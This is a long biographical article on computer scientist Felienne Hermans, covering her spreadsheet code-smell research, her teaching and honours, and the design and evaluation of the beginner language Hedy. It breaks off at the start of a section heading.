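# Felienne Hermans: from spreadsheet research to computing education

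## Career, school teaching and honours

Felienne Hermans is a Dutch computer scientist who studies how people learn to program and how to teach them. She is professor of Computer Science Education at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) and teaches computer science at a secondary school one day a week. She designed Hedy, a programming language for beginners, and wrote *The Programmer's Brain*, a book for software developers about how their minds work. She comments on software and artificial intelligence in the Dutch press, often on their place in schools.

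Hermans began her research with spreadsheets. For her doctorate at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), she applied software engineering methods to Excel files, and she founded a company, Infotron, that built a tool for finding spreadsheet errors. An accountant who fills a sheet with formulas has written a program, usually without thinking of it as one. Such a person is an end-user programmer, someone who builds programs as part of another job and without training as a software developer. The biography that accompanies a talk by Hermans, *What Is Programming Anyway?*, defines the term more loosely as anyone who programs without thinking of themselves as a programmer, which includes a ten-year-old making a game as well as the accountant. A 2019 doctoral thesis at TU Delft by A. A. S. Swidan, who has supervised student theses with Hermans, investigated the difficulties end-users have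 in creating programs, covering both spreadsheet users and schoolchildren learning to program.

Hermans had argued for years that everyone should learn to program before many people outside her field took an interest. Early in 2021 she told the newspaper NRC that contact with programming at primary school is "part of citizenship", according to Leiden University's *Programming to understand the world*. Journalists began asking her different questions after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In the list of press appearances on her website, the entries for 2015 mostly concern spreadsheets and her online Excel course, while three of those for 2023 concern ChatGPT, including an NRC article on whether schools should ban or embrace it. Journalists probably turned to her because she had by then spent a decade working on software that non-programmers write and several years on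 how children learn to write it. In an interview for VU Amsterdam's *Felienne Hermans on human-centred education in the age of AI*, she notes the irony that people who used to call programming lessons unnecessary now want students to understand algorithms so that they can use AI. She also sits on a taskforce on AI in education that VU runs with the University of Amsterdam.

### The field and its vocabulary

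At Leiden University, Hermans supervised student theses in computing education research, the study of how people learn programming and computer science and how to teach them. According to the list kept by LIACS, the university's computer science institute, one student examined misconceptions about programming among children aged 8 to 11, another studied what novices get wrong about loops, and a third measured the effect of a programming summer camp on pupils' confidence and stereotypes.

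Much of a beginner's trouble comes from syntax, the rules for which words and symbols a programming language accepts and in what order. To display the word "Hello" in Java, one types `System.out.println("Hello");`. If the semicolon is missing or the first letter is lowercase, the program does not run. Hermans uses this line as an example in VU Amsterdam's *Make programming language human and inclusive* (2023), where she argues that such codes are sometimes technically necessary but more often a convention, and that they are hardest for learners who do not speak English.

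A block-based language lets pupils think about what a program should do before they have to learn syntax. In Scratch, the best-known example, they build a program by snapping coloured blocks together on the screen, and blocks that do not belong together will not connect. But professional programmers type text, so pupils who continue programming have to learn syntax eventually.

### Delft: a lecture hall and a quarter of a million enrolments

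Hermans took a master's degree in computer science at Eindhoven University of Technology and a doctorate at Delft. TU Delft's *Dr. Felienne Hermans* dates her thesis, *Analyzing and visualizing spreadsheets*, to 23 January 2013 and lists Arie van Deursen and Martin Pinzger as her supervisors. She stayed at Delft as an assistant professor in the Software Engineering Research Group, where her team was called the Spreadsheet Lab. She announced on her blog that the appointment was for at least five years.

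The post included teaching, which gradually took up more of her attention. In *Teaching Vision*, a statement of her approach and record, Hermans (2017) dates the start of her tenure track to March 2013 and describes two courses on campus. One was the final project of the bachelor's degree, with about 100 students a year. She introduced a system that let them choose among companies' projects, form teams and invite a supervisor without exchanging many emails. She had proposed the other course herself, an elective called "Programming and Data Science for the 99%" for master's students in every subject except computer science. Her head of section doubted that enough students would come. Hermans put up posters all over the campus, and about 70 students registered in 2014–15, of whom 37 passed. Two years later, 262 enrolled and 161 finished, a slightly larger share.

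In 2015–16 she "flipped" this course: students watched videos and read at home, and used class time for exercises and discussion. For the final assignment they analysed a dataset of their choice, and they also made YouTube videos explaining ideas about data, because Hermans saw little point in homework done only for a grade. For 2017–18 she planned a Python course along the same lines, built from small exercises, citing Raymond Lister's finding that students need practice with programming concepts in concrete situations before they can reason about them formally.

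Video also allowed Hermans to teach people outside Delft. She made five massive open online courses (MOOCs) on subjects including data analysis in Excel and programming in Scratch, with versions of the Scratch course for children and for teachers. In the 2017 statement she puts the audience at over 250,000 people. OE Global's *Felienne Hermans*, the citation for an award she received the next year, gives the figure as more than 250,000 enrolments. This is safer, because one person can enrol in several courses and many who enrol in a free course never finish it. Hermans also regarded the courses as part of her research. They publicised her results, produced data on how people learn, and gave her and her Delft colleagues a place to recruit participants for studies.

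On Saturdays she taught children at a community centre in Rotterdam to program in Scratch and Python and with Arduino, a small circuit board for building electronic gadgets. On her VU Amsterdam staff profile, *prof. dr. ir. Felienne Hermans*, she traces Hedy to her experience of teaching children. She also helped found Joy of Coding, an annual Rotterdam conference meant to bring academics and working programmers together.

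### Leiden, and then a chair among educationalists

In 2018 Hermans moved to Leiden, where she became associate professor at LIACS. There she set up the Programming Education Research Lab (PERL), which officially opened on 5 March 2019 before colleagues, schoolteachers and policymakers. A database of computer science authors lists her at Leiden until 2022.

By then many Dutch schools wanted to teach programming but did not know how, and Hermans hoped that PERL would give them a scientific answer. She already leaned towards direct instruction, which relies on explanation, drill and a lot of practice, and at the time of the opening she was working out a model of it for programming lessons. In Leiden University's *The mission of Felienne Hermans* (2019), she says that children learn better this way than through discovery-based learning, in which they get few instructions and find things out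 for themselves. She attributes the discovery-based tradition to the inventor of programming for children (presumably Seymour Papert, one of the makers of the language Logo).

During her Leiden years she also spent one day a week at VU, where she taught future computer science teachers, according to QCon's *Speaker* biography. In January 2021 she won the Dutch Prize for ICT Research, and NRC put her on its front page. In *ICT Prize winners* (2025), published by the national ICT research platform IPN, she says that VU noticed the article and decided to offer her a full professorship. She says this might have happened anyway, but suspects the prize sped it up. VU Magazine's *Personalia edition november 2022* (2022) announced the appointment on 8 November 2022, and on 15 June 2023 she gave her inaugural lecture, on programming languages that suit the way people learn.

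Her chair belongs to the Teacher Academy of the Faculty of Behavioural and Movement Sciences, which is unusual for a computer scientist and matters for how she sees her discipline. The academy trains teachers, and everyone there agrees that students must be able to teach a class by the end of the year. Hermans told Kamburjan (2024), in *Training or Education?*, that computer science departments have no such agreement and do not know whether they are educating scientists or programmers. If the aim is to educate scientists, she finds it odd that the standard international curriculum has no course on research methods. She also sees a problem with educating programmers, because few professors have built and maintained large software systems themselves. She teaches both computer science students and trainee teachers.

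### One day a week at school

She also teaches secondary school pupils. For some years she taught one day a week in the Codasium program at Lyceum Kralingen in Rotterdam, and she was still there when Kamburjan's interview appeared in September 2024. She now works at Open Schoolgemeenschap Bijlmer (OSB) in Amsterdam. VU's register of side jobs lists 1 May 2025 as her start date, and her speaker biography, Sessionize's *Felienne Hermans*, describes her as teaching computer science there one day a week. Some conference pages name the wrong school because they use biographies from her time in Rotterdam.

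The work has given her a low opinion of the official curriculum. She told Kamburjan that university professors wrote it without really understanding teenagers. One of its goals is for pupils to judge how elegant an algorithm is, which her third-year university students cannot do. She has also found that pupils insist on knowing why they are learning something. University students want to know too, but they have chosen the subject and are more patient, so their lecturers can get away with not explaining. Hermans calls the pupils' demand "fantastic" because it forces a teacher to justify each decision.

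Hermans also writes about school practice. In *AI in week 44*, published in November 2026, Hermans (2026) reported that her school had changed the *profielwerkstuk*, the large final assignment of Dutch secondary education, into a project that pupils carry out, present and defend. She had disliked the old form of the assignment since long before chatbots were able to write it.

### From radio to newspaper and newsletter

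Hermans became a host of SE Radio, a podcast for software engineers, in 2016. She also had a column on BNR, a Dutch national business radio station, and a quarterly column in *De Ingenieur*, a Dutch magazine for engineers. The BNR column was weekly by her own account, but the conference profile *Felienne Hermans* says it was every two weeks. Her VU profile still lists both columns, while her current speaker biography instead lists a monthly column in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and a weekly newsletter.

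The newsletter is in Dutch, with occasional pieces for English readers. Its recent issues have titles such as "AI in week 45", but they cover more than AI. In that issue, published on 8 November, Hermans (2026) writes about AI in recipes, essays, offices and classrooms, but also about a podcast on the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace and the launch party for her new book, *Vierkante ogen* ("Square eyes"). She links to a translation of her latest *Volkskrant* column, on AI and religion.

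### Honours

The first three of her main honours were for teaching. In January 2016, TU Delft and the Dutch education press reported that her online data analysis course had won a Wharton-QS award as the best educational innovation project in Europe. According to the university, the awards are given by a centre at the Wharton School, the business school in Philadelphia, and QS, the company behind the QS World University Rankings. They look for new teaching methods that engage students in active learning or use technology to tailor education to the individual, and judge entries on innovation, impact, and depth or scalability.

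Hermans received the SURF Education Award in November 2017. SURF, the organisation through which Dutch educational and research institutions cooperate on ICT, gives the award to people who use ICT to renew education and make it more accessible. SURF (2026) also announced Hermans as the opening speaker of its education days on 10 November 2026, with a talk on why technology needs the social sciences.

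In 2018 the Open Education Consortium, an international body now called OE Global, gave her an Open Education Award for Excellence in the educator category. The category honours teachers who have published or used a substantial body of open course material for at least a year, and whose example has led colleagues to share more of theirs. According to the citation, she had supported open and online education since 2014, and her work included the Saturday lessons and the MOOCs. That same winter she received a smaller honour as one of the five winners of the first Techionista Awards for women in technology, as TU Delft's *Felienne Hermans won the Techionista Award* (2018) reported.

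Hermans received the 2021 Dutch Prize for ICT Research, which goes each year to one scientist, at most 15 years past the doctorate, for innovative work or a breakthrough in the field. IPN awards it together with the Dutch Research Council (NWO), through the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities, and the winner receives €50,000 to spend freely on research. Three professors chose her from six candidates: Jos Baeten of the national research centre for mathematics and computer science, Bart Jacobs of Radboud University and Inald Lagendijk of TU Delft. IPN's *Felienne Hermans receives Dutch Prize for ICT Research 2021* (2021) attributes their choice to her research into making computer science and programming accessible to a wide audience, and to her pioneering part in establishing a new direction in Dutch ICT research and education. The jury singled out her work for children and the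 language that came of it, Hedy, which she had launched the year before.

In Leiden University's *Felienne Hermans receives Dutch Prize for ICT Research 2021* (2021), Hermans calls the prize a good signal, for everyone in educational research, that the study of learning to program counts as ICT research. A jury of established computer scientists had chosen her work on teaching over that of five other candidates. In February 2025, the Royal Holland Society, which dates from 1752 and is the oldest learned society in the Netherlands, made her a scientific member (VU Amsterdam, *VU scientists appointed as members of KHMW*, 2025).

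## Spreadsheets treated as code

Spreadsheet formulas, like source code, contain constants, conditions such as IF, and references to values stored elsewhere. In her 2013 thesis, Hermans argued from this similarity that the methods software engineers use to maintain programs should also apply to spreadsheets. The need is large because end-user programmers outnumber professional ones, and what they build can matter just as much to their employers (Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2015, *Detecting and refactoring code smells in spreadsheet formulas*).

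When Hermans began her doctorate in 2008, her original subject was the gap between business users, who know what a program should do, and the programmers who write it. Many business users had already bridged that gap themselves in Excel. At first she treated their files partly as a source of information for programmers. One early technique turned a spreadsheet into a class diagram, a plan of the parts of a program. IdeaMensch's profile of Hermans, from her time as head of Infotron, describes two lines of work: extracting what companies had stored in Excel so they could move it to other platforms, and assessing whether their spreadsheets were sound. Her best-known spreadsheet papers belong to the second line and help people who plan to keep using Excel.

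Hermans, Jansen, Roy and colleagues (2016) later extended the comparison beyond formulas in *Spreadsheets are Code*. They argue that spreadsheets resemble software in what people use them for, what they can express and how hard they are to maintain. They attribute the success of spreadsheets largely to qualities that many programming languages lack, such as liveness, which means that results change as soon as the user types.

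### Handing over a spreadsheet

To find out what spreadsheet users needed, Hermans went to Robeco, a Dutch asset manager with about 1,600 employees and more than €130 billion under management. *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams* (Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2010) describes interviews with 27 of its staff. The three researchers presented the work in 2011 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. The interviewees spent an average of three hours a day in Excel. Their spreadsheets lasted more than five years, and 13 analysts used each one.

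The researchers began with open questions, and many interviewees described problems that arose when a spreadsheet was passed to someone else. The recipient might be a new colleague, an auditor, or a programmer who had to replace the spreadsheet with custom software. About 85% of the interviewees often passed spreadsheets on, and 70% had struggled to understand one they were given. They most wanted to know how the worksheets, the tabs of the file, depended on one another (mentioned in 44% of the interview notes) and which cells the formulas referred to (38%). Excel could draw arrows between cells, but users had to switch them on one cell at a time, and the arrows did not show links between worksheets.

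Hermans's tool reads a spreadsheet file and draws its whole structure as a dataflow diagram, which shows where data comes from and what happens to it. For example, a grading spreadsheet might hold Richard Griffin's exam mark in C4, his lab mark in D4 and their average in E4. The tool first sorts the cells into formulas, data, labels and empty cells. It then groups adjacent cells into blocks and looks for names along the edges of each block, so that C4 becomes "exam Richard Griffin". Next it draws a box for each mark, with arrows leading to a process named AVERAGE and from there to the overall grade. Finally, it nests cells inside blocks and blocks inside worksheets. The user starts with a map of the worksheets, on which a thicker arrow means more references, and can open a worksheet or a single formula to see the detail.

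Of the 27 interviewees, 21 thought such diagrams would help them in their work. The researchers also watched nine real handovers, three for each kind of receiver. Before the three handovers to a colleague, the owners had called their spreadsheets uncomplicated, but in each handover, questions about the source of some of the data came up more than once. An auditor said the diagram led him "straight to the fishy parts". One owner felt that the diagrams showed only half the picture because they left out Visual Basic scripts, and two auditors complained that links to outside files and databases were missing. These results are evidence that people liked the tool and could use it, but the researchers did not time handovers with and without a diagram or count the misunderstandings in each, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

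The prototype, GyroSAT, needed Microsoft's programming software to display its diagrams, and few analysts had a copy. The team therefore built a standalone version, which Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2011) describe in *Breviz*. Robeco's staff also used it on their own when the maker of a spreadsheet had left or was on holiday. Only a third of the spreadsheets had documentation, and some staff added it by pasting the map of worksheets into the file.

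### From spaghetti to smells

The analysts also judged spreadsheets by their diagrams, which Hermans had not planned. Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2012) report in *Detecting and Visualizing Inter-Worksheet Smells in Spreadsheets* that the analysts thought less of a spreadsheet whose diagram was a tangle of arrows.

Programmers make similar judgements about code. A code smell is a pattern suggesting that a program will be hard to understand or change, even if it works correctly. Martin Fowler described many of them in his 1999 book *Refactoring*, along with refactorings, which repair a program's structure without changing its results. Hermans and her supervisors first translated smells between parts of a program into smells between worksheets. For example, a formula has "feature envy" if it refers mainly to cells on another worksheet, where it would probably be better placed.

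They then defined five smells in single formulas, each measured by a number that a computer can count. To decide which numbers were too high, they used EUSES, a collection of 4,223 spreadsheets that other researchers had published in 2005. Its 426,986 formulas include many copies, because users write a formula once and drag it down a column. Counting each set of copies once left 55,736 unique formulas. For each smell, they set the thresholds for low, moderate and high risk at the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles of these formulas.

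| Smell | What the tool counts | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple operations | functions in the formula | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Multiple references | ranges the formula refers to | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Conditional complexity | conditions such as IF | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long calculation chain | steps on the longest path back to the inputs | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Duplicated formulas | other formulas on the worksheet that share a part with this one | 6 | 9 | 13 |

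The formula SUM(A1:A5;B7;C18;C19;F19) adds up a column of five cells and four cells scattered over the sheet. A single cell counts as a range, so the formula refers to five ranges, which is between the thresholds of 4 and 6 and makes the risk moderate. The formula is easy to recognize as a sum, but it is hard to find the cells and work out why they belong together. One remedy is to move the four scattered values into A6 to A9 and write SUM(A1:A9). (The paper has A10, one cell too far, which is harmless as long as A10 is empty.) But other formulas may use the moved cells, and could then have the same smell.

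These thresholds measure how unusual a formula is among the formulas in EUSES. Nobody had shown that formulas above them go wrong more often.

Duplication takes more work to detect. Suppose E2 contains MIN(A2:D2)+10%, E3 contains MIN(A3:D3)+20%, and so on down the column. The references differ as text, so the tool rewrites each one as a position relative to the formula's own cell. Both formulas then begin with MIN(RC[-4]:RC[-1]), the minimum of the four cells to the left. To refactor them, the user leaves only MIN(A2:D2) in E2, copies it down the column, and puts E2+10% in F2 and E3+20% in F3. If the calculation should later use the maximum, the user can change E2 and copy it down again instead of editing every row separately.

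The drawback is a longer calculation chain. F2 now depends on E2, which depends on the data, so a reader has one more step to trace. Splitting up a long formula has the same effect, while merging the steps of a chain makes the formulas longer again. The researchers found 487 cases of a smell in a formula in ten spreadsheets from Robeco and worked out repairs. Up to four refactorings were enough to fix all but 27 cases, 25 of which were long calculation chains. The tool only suggested the repairs, and spreadsheet owners would have had to make them by hand.

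### What ten owners said

Hermans and colleagues asked ten finance professionals at Robeco each for a large, complicated spreadsheet that they often worked with. The tool coloured the smelly cells yellow, orange or red, and each owner went through the results with an interviewer. Nine agreed with every marked cell. The tenth thought the tool was too strict about three cells, each with five references and four operations.

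Many owners had trouble reading their own formulas. One needed ten minutes to explain a formula with many references, and another called a formula that referred to 17 ranges "a real puzzle". Eight had hardly ever considered that somebody else might have to understand their work. Owners said that long formulas grow over time, as someone starts with a sum, then rounds it, then adds something, until the formula runs to two lines. Even the two owners who tried to keep formulas short let them grow under a deadline, and nobody routinely tidied up afterwards.

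The owners were less sure what to do about the smells. Of the nine whose formulas had too many references, only one could say how to split them up. Of the five with long calculation chains, two agreed that theirs, of 10 and 17 steps, needed restructuring, and three said that the calculation required every step. Two owners had nested too many conditions, and both apologised for it. This smell, conditional complexity, was also the rarest in EUSES, perhaps because people already know that nested IFs are hard to read.

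The only outright mistakes were in formulas marked for duplication. In two spreadsheets, the tool marked a formula that shared a part with the others in its column but differed from them slightly, and the owners confirmed that the difference was wrong. Excel had already flagged one of the two with a small green triangle. Where formulas only repeated a calculation, four owners wanted it in one place and two saw no harm in the repetition, which most programmers would have removed. So the smells mainly identified formulas that were hard to read, and occasionally an error. The researchers had given the owners a list of the smells, with explanations, before the interviews, which makes the owners' agreement weaker evidence.

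### Enron's spreadsheets

EUSES was of limited use for research on business software because most of its files came from the public web. Companies seldom share their own spreadsheets, which may contain pricing models or embarrassing errors. The legal investigation of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, made the company's e-mail public. For *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014) extracted the Excel attachments from this archive, removed duplicates and published the result as a new corpus. ICSE accepted the paper for 2015. Emerson Murphy-Hill was then at North Carolina State University.

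They could analyse 15,770 spreadsheets, of which 9,120 contained formulas. In 24% of those 9,120, at least one formula showed an Excel error value, such as #DIV/0! for a division by zero or #REF! for an invalid reference. An affected formula had on average 9.6 others depending on it, so these values can spread.

The 24% cannot serve as an estimate of how many spreadsheets gave wrong answers, and the true share could be higher or lower. Some error values may have been expected by the spreadsheet's author, such as the #DIV/0! that a formula shows when it divides by a cell nobody has filled in yet. Other formulas are wrong but show an ordinary number and no warning, for example when they add up the wrong column. To find those mistakes, the researchers would have had to know what each author meant to calculate.

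Of the Enron spreadsheets with formulas, 49.5% had at least one smell at the lowest threshold, compared with 42.7% in EUSES. These figures are not quite comparable because the Enron count includes a sixth smell, constants typed into formulas. Comparing individual smells is more reliable. Long calculation chains occurred in 22.3% of the Enron files and 9.0% of the EUSES files, whereas duplication was less common at Enron, at 4.8% against 10.8%. The longest chain led to a single formula through 1,205 cells. To understand that formula, a reader would have to follow the references across 250 columns, continue on a higher row, and repeat this several times, while watching for places where the operation changed.

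Such formulas were rare. In *Enron versus EUSES* (2015), Jansen, a colleague of Hermans at Delft, compared the two corpora and found that the median formula in both has a chain of one step. The corpora were also similar in size, in the links between cells and in the complexity of formulas. Most of the differences were negligible, even where they were statistically significant. This is compatible with the higher smell figures for Enron, because a single formula above a threshold makes a whole file smelly, and Enron's files had on average 2,223 formulas to EUSES's 372. But Jansen's results weaken the case for smells as an explanation of spreadsheet errors. He reasons that if most formulas are simple, complexity is unlikely to be the main cause of the high error rate, and he suggests looking at the design of spreadsheet software instead.

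Other findings support the comparison with code more directly. Excel lets users name a range of cells, and two-thirds of the named ranges at Enron consisted of one cell. People were apparently using names as programmers use variables. Employees also e-mailed about 100 spreadsheets a day, and a fifth of the messages that attached or mentioned a spreadsheet contained words such as "update", "revised" or "new version". Hermans and Murphy-Hill read this as a sign that Enron had no version control, the software programmers use to track successive versions of a file.

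The Enron archive may not be typical. It covers 2000 and 2001, and it contains only spreadsheets that somebody e-mailed. Hermans and Murphy-Hill reply that spreadsheets stay in use for a long time, and that subpoenaed files give a truer picture than files a company has chosen to share. But the archive still comes from a single company, which went bankrupt. Jansen found that only six of the fifteen most used functions at Enron were also among the top fifteen in EUSES, so habits seem to vary with the company or the kind of work.

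### Infotron and the critics

The Delft research had become a business before the Enron study. According to Microsoft's *Infotron*, a promotional article by one of the doctorate's sponsors, a bank wanted to buy Hermans's prototype at once. The article names Rabobank, although the published studies took place at Robeco. According to YES!Delft's *PerfectXL (Infotron)*, Hermans founded Infotron in 2010 with Arie van Deursen, her supervisor, and Matéo Mol. She was the majority shareholder and ran the company at first. Its early customers included the bank ING and the airline KLM. After finishing her thesis she chose research over business, and Mol later became chief executive.

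Infotron later launched PerfectXL, an online service that maps the links between worksheets and flags risky formulas. In his blog post *Managing Complex Spreadsheets*, Van Deursen explains its use with a mistake of his own. He once released incorrect grades to his students because he had left out the last argument of VLOOKUP, a function that looks up a value in a table. Without that argument, Excel accepts an approximate match. He already knew about this risk, which PerfectXL reports.

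Other researchers who worked with the smells found faults in them. *Automated Refactoring of Nested-IF Formulae in Spreadsheets* (2017) casts doubt on the corpus used to set the thresholds. EUSES spreadsheets contain an average of three formulas with a condition, compared with 217 in Enron spreadsheets and 1,193 in the paper's own collection. This suggests that EUSES includes many toy spreadsheets by people who rarely write formulas. If so, a threshold taken from EUSES may be too low for professional work. Hermans and colleagues had suggested setting separate thresholds for each field or even each company.

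Koch, Hofer and Wotawa (2018), in *On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information*, note that no substantial evidence yet ties smells to faults. They suspect that the link exists, partly because people in one case study felt that spreadsheets with fewer smells were better and easier to maintain. They also object that when a user copies a smelly formula down a column, tools often report every copy. Their method groups related cells and reports a smell, such as a long calculation chain, once per group.

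Researchers still use the corpora and papers as they turn to AI that works in spreadsheets. *Auto-Formula* (2024), a method for recommending formulas, cites the Enron study and two of Hermans's other spreadsheet papers. *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, cites EUSES and the Enron e-mail archive.

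## Hedy, a programming language taught in levels

After finding code smells in spreadsheets, Hermans looked for them in programs for children. *Do Code Smells Hamper Novice Programming?* (Hermans and Aivaloglou, 2016) reports a controlled experiment with 61 beginners in Scratch. According to Delta, the university's news outlet, they were pupils in Delft aged 12 to 14. One group received a tidy program, another a version with a very long script, and a third a version that repeated the same code in several places. All three groups did the same tasks. Pupils with the long script understood their program less well. Repetition mainly hurt pupils when they had to change the program, and it could even help them explain what the program did. Hermans thinks it helped because facts such as the maximum number of points appeared in several places and were easier to find. The experiment was a stricter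 test than the interviews at Robeco because it measured what people could do with smelly code, not their opinion of it.

A second experiment used a method from reading lessons, where beginners often read aloud. Swidan and Hermans (2019) expected that pupils would understand code better if they read it aloud. For *The Effect of Reading Code Aloud on Comprehension*, they taught programming to 49 primary school pupils, some of whom read the code aloud during the lessons. In *Hedy*, the first paper on her language, Hermans (2020) cites the experiment as evidence that saying code aloud helps people remember it, a narrower benefit than understanding it. She also says that symbols such as `==` and `:` should be postponed partly because they are hard to pronounce.

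### From Python lessons to Hedy

Syntax is an obstacle even for good students. Hermans cites a study in which the best students had syntax errors in half of the code they submitted, and weak students in 73%. She also cites a study of 37 million compilation attempts by 250,000 students, in which the most common error was a mismatched bracket.

She ran into the problem herself in the 2018–19 school year, when she taught Python to 12-year-olds. In *The Story of Building Hedy*, Hermans (2024) recalls that she and a colleague gave the first two classes the same online puzzles as her university students. The pupils mostly struggled with error messages, and many wanted to drop the subject. Hermans concluded that learning new ideas and new symbols at the same time overloaded their working memory. With the next class, she instead explained every detail of Python and had the pupils practise on paper,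 down to the spelling of `print`. They learned more but found programming boring, because they had come to make things and she would not let them.

That summer Hermans saw a presentation about Racket, a teaching language with levels. Its lower levels forbid some constructions that confuse beginners, and its higher levels allow more. She wondered about the reverse, a language that starts permissive and becomes stricter. She wrote a first version in December 2019 and released Hedy in March 2020.

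Hermans modeled Hedy on the way children learn to write. They begin with lowercase letters, and teachers ask for capitals, full stops and commas only later. Hedy is a gradual programming language, taught in levels that each add a few commands or syntax rules. Earlier teaching languages also grew in steps, but a correct program generally remained correct as the language grew, whereas a line that works at one level of Hedy may be wrong at the next. Hermans knew of no earlier language that changed its syntax in this way.

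Hermans set six design rules for the language. A concept first appears in its simplest form and returns at least twice in other forms, and only one aspect of it changes at a time. Brackets and colons come as late as possible. New forms of different concepts alternate, so that pupils have time to practise each one. The sixth rule is that pupils can make a simple but meaningful program at every level. Looking back in 2024, Hermans noticed that the first five rules reduce the mental effort of learning and only the sixth gives pupils a reason to learn. One of her pupils had asked why anyone would type `print("Hello world")` when they could type the text in Microsoft Word.

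### One program at three levels

The current documentation, Hedy's *Background information*, includes this program for level 2:

```
name is Hedy
print Hi my name is name
```

The first line stores the word "Hedy" under the label `name`. The second should introduce her, but it displays "Hi my Hedy is Hedy", because Hedy replaces the label wherever it occurs. At this level the pupil can only choose a different label or rephrase the sentence. Quotation marks solve the problem at level 4 by separating ordinary text from labels:

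```
name is Hedy
print 'Hi my name is ' name
```

The pupil has by now run into the problem that quotation marks solve. In the level 4 lessons, pupils also copy their own stories and games from the previous level and repair them by adding the marks. At level 16, the last, the program looks like this:

```
name = 'Hedy'
print('Hi my name is ', name)
```

Python runs this version unchanged. Hedy introduces the equals sign at level 7. Round brackets and the comma between text and label come at level 13.

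Levels 1 to 8 form the Basic section, with questions, lists, choices, sums and the repetition of a single line. Levels 9 to 12, called Advanced, add indentation, loops and simple functions. The last four levels, called Expert, replace Hedy's own forms with those of Python, so lists and functions stop working at level 13 until pupils learn to write them the Python way. The documentation therefore recommends the Expert levels only for classes that want to continue with a language such as Python. Even at level 16, Hedy differs from Python. Weijsenfeld (2026), in *Hedy*, a presentation at the open-source conference FOSDEM, shows a game at that level that picks a random item with `choices[random]`, which is not how standard Python does it.

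Hedy translates each program into Python before running it. Every level has a grammar, a formal description of the lines allowed. A parser uses the grammar to identify the command on each line, and Hedy then writes the equivalent Python, adding the symbols the pupil did not need to type. At level 1, `print Hello!` becomes `print('Hello!')`. The first version ran the result in the browser with Skulpt, a Python interpreter written in JavaScript, so schools had nothing to install.

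Because the early levels have only a few commands, Hedy can also give better error messages. The level 1 grammar deliberately accepts an unknown word followed by text, so that someone who types `prnt Hello World` is asked whether they meant `print`. But the missing punctuation made Hedy harder to build, because parsers use brackets and commas to separate the parts of a program. The parsing method that could handle Hedy's ambiguous lines did not work with the ready-made support for indentation, so Hermans eventually wrote her own indentation support, which she calls "haphazard and ugly". Until early 2021, Hedy had only seven levels.

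### Evidence of use and of learning

A conference on computing education rejected the first paper about Hedy in March 2020 as a nice idea without enough evidence. Then schools closed because of the pandemic, and Leiden University recommended Hedy to parents at home. Within three weeks Hermans had collected 11,133 programs. She left out the ready-made examples and analysed the remaining 9,714, all from levels 1 to 7. The new paper appeared at ICER, another computing education conference, and won the conference's award for the most innovative work.

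Of the 9,714 programs, 1,363 (14.0%) contained an error. (The paper gives 12.2%, which is the share of all 11,133.) Hermans cautiously compares this with the 50% to 73% for students in ordinary text languages, and points out that Hedy's first seven levels also contain fewer concepts. The median program was only two lines long, and she had not measured how much programming the users already knew. The low error rate shows that people could get Hedy programs to run, but it is little evidence of whether they would make fewer mistakes in Python later.

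Hermans read all the faulty programs herself. In 251 of them, people had used code from the wrong level, usually an earlier one. The gradual design itself causes this kind of mistake, which affected 2.6% of the programs, a rate she considered acceptable. Other errors came from treating Hedy as ordinary language. Someone wrote `choices are` instead of `choices is` because the list had several items, and someone else asked the computer to "choose a number above 0 and below 10". Some people typed the commands in Dutch or Spanish.

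In the first classroom study, *Gradual Programming in Hedy* (2021), Gilsing and Hermans observed 39 children aged 11 to 14 during six weeks of online lessons and gave them a written survey. They reported that the children liked controlling the difficulty themselves and often used the built-in examples, but disliked it when a command changed between levels and wanted clearer error messages. One child had read "You typed , but that is not allowed" as a ban on typing, because the comma that Hedy had rejected looked like part of the sentence. A longer version by Gilsing, Pelay and Hermans, *Design Implementation and evaluation of the Hedy programming language* (2022), reports that the children still struggled to remember commands and write correct syntax.

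Both studies describe only people who used Hedy. Without a comparison group that learned Python directly or started with Scratch, they cannot show that Hedy teaches programming better. Hermans and her colleagues could only informally compare the 39 children with earlier Python classes at the same school. Hedy's home page, *Textual programming for the classroom*, calls the step-by-step method "A scientifically proven way to learn!" That is more than the two studies support, although Hermans based the design on earlier research into memory and the learning of punctuation.

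The evidence that people use Hedy is much stronger. Users ran 100,000 programs in 2020, and by 2022 the total had passed two million, according to the programming conference ECOOP (2022). Hermans (2024) reported about 500,000 users a month in an abstract for an invited talk. Teachers also recommend Hedy to each other, and 80% of those who create an account do so because of another teacher. Hedy's website quotes enthusiastic teachers, including one who reported never having seen such engagement in a class, but the project selected these comments itself.

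Hermans thinks the translations, the lesson materials and the community around them probably contributed more to this growth than the levels did. She sometimes jokes that a translated Python with the same materials might have been just as popular.

### Programmers' objections and teachers' needs

Parents who program often ask Hermans whether it frustrates children when the rules change. She answers that it does, but less than having to learn everything at once. Rules in other subjects also change as children advance. Young children learn that taking six from five leaves nothing, and hear about negative numbers later. They learn that eight divided by three is two with remainder two before they learn fractions and decimals. Others have told her that Hedy makes programming too easy, or that "wrong syntax" damages children's brains. She replies that programming courses are unusual in requiring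 beginners to use the full professional language. She suspects this is because the subject began at universities, where it was taught by programmers, few of whom had any training in teaching.

Schoolteachers had a more practical problem. "Hedy looks cool and very understandable," one told Hermans, "but how do I use it in the classroom?" Hermans had designed it for a child working alone at a computer, as she had once worked. When she visited other teachers' lessons, she realized how much of her own teaching was missing from the website. In her lessons, she would explain a concept at the board, show a program and ask the class to predict the result before anyone opened a laptop.

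Teachers can now run code inside Hedy's slides, and write and share their own lessons. They can also close levels, so that fast pupils do not race ahead and hesitant ones eventually move on. Hermans came to believe that lessons should include some open programming exercises, but not too many. In 2024 she planned more work on paper, and Weijsenfeld presented plans for 2026 that include workbooks in which pupils predict what a program will do. Paper exercises had bored Hermans's third Python class, but with Hedy pupils can also make programs from the first lesson.

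### More than translated keywords

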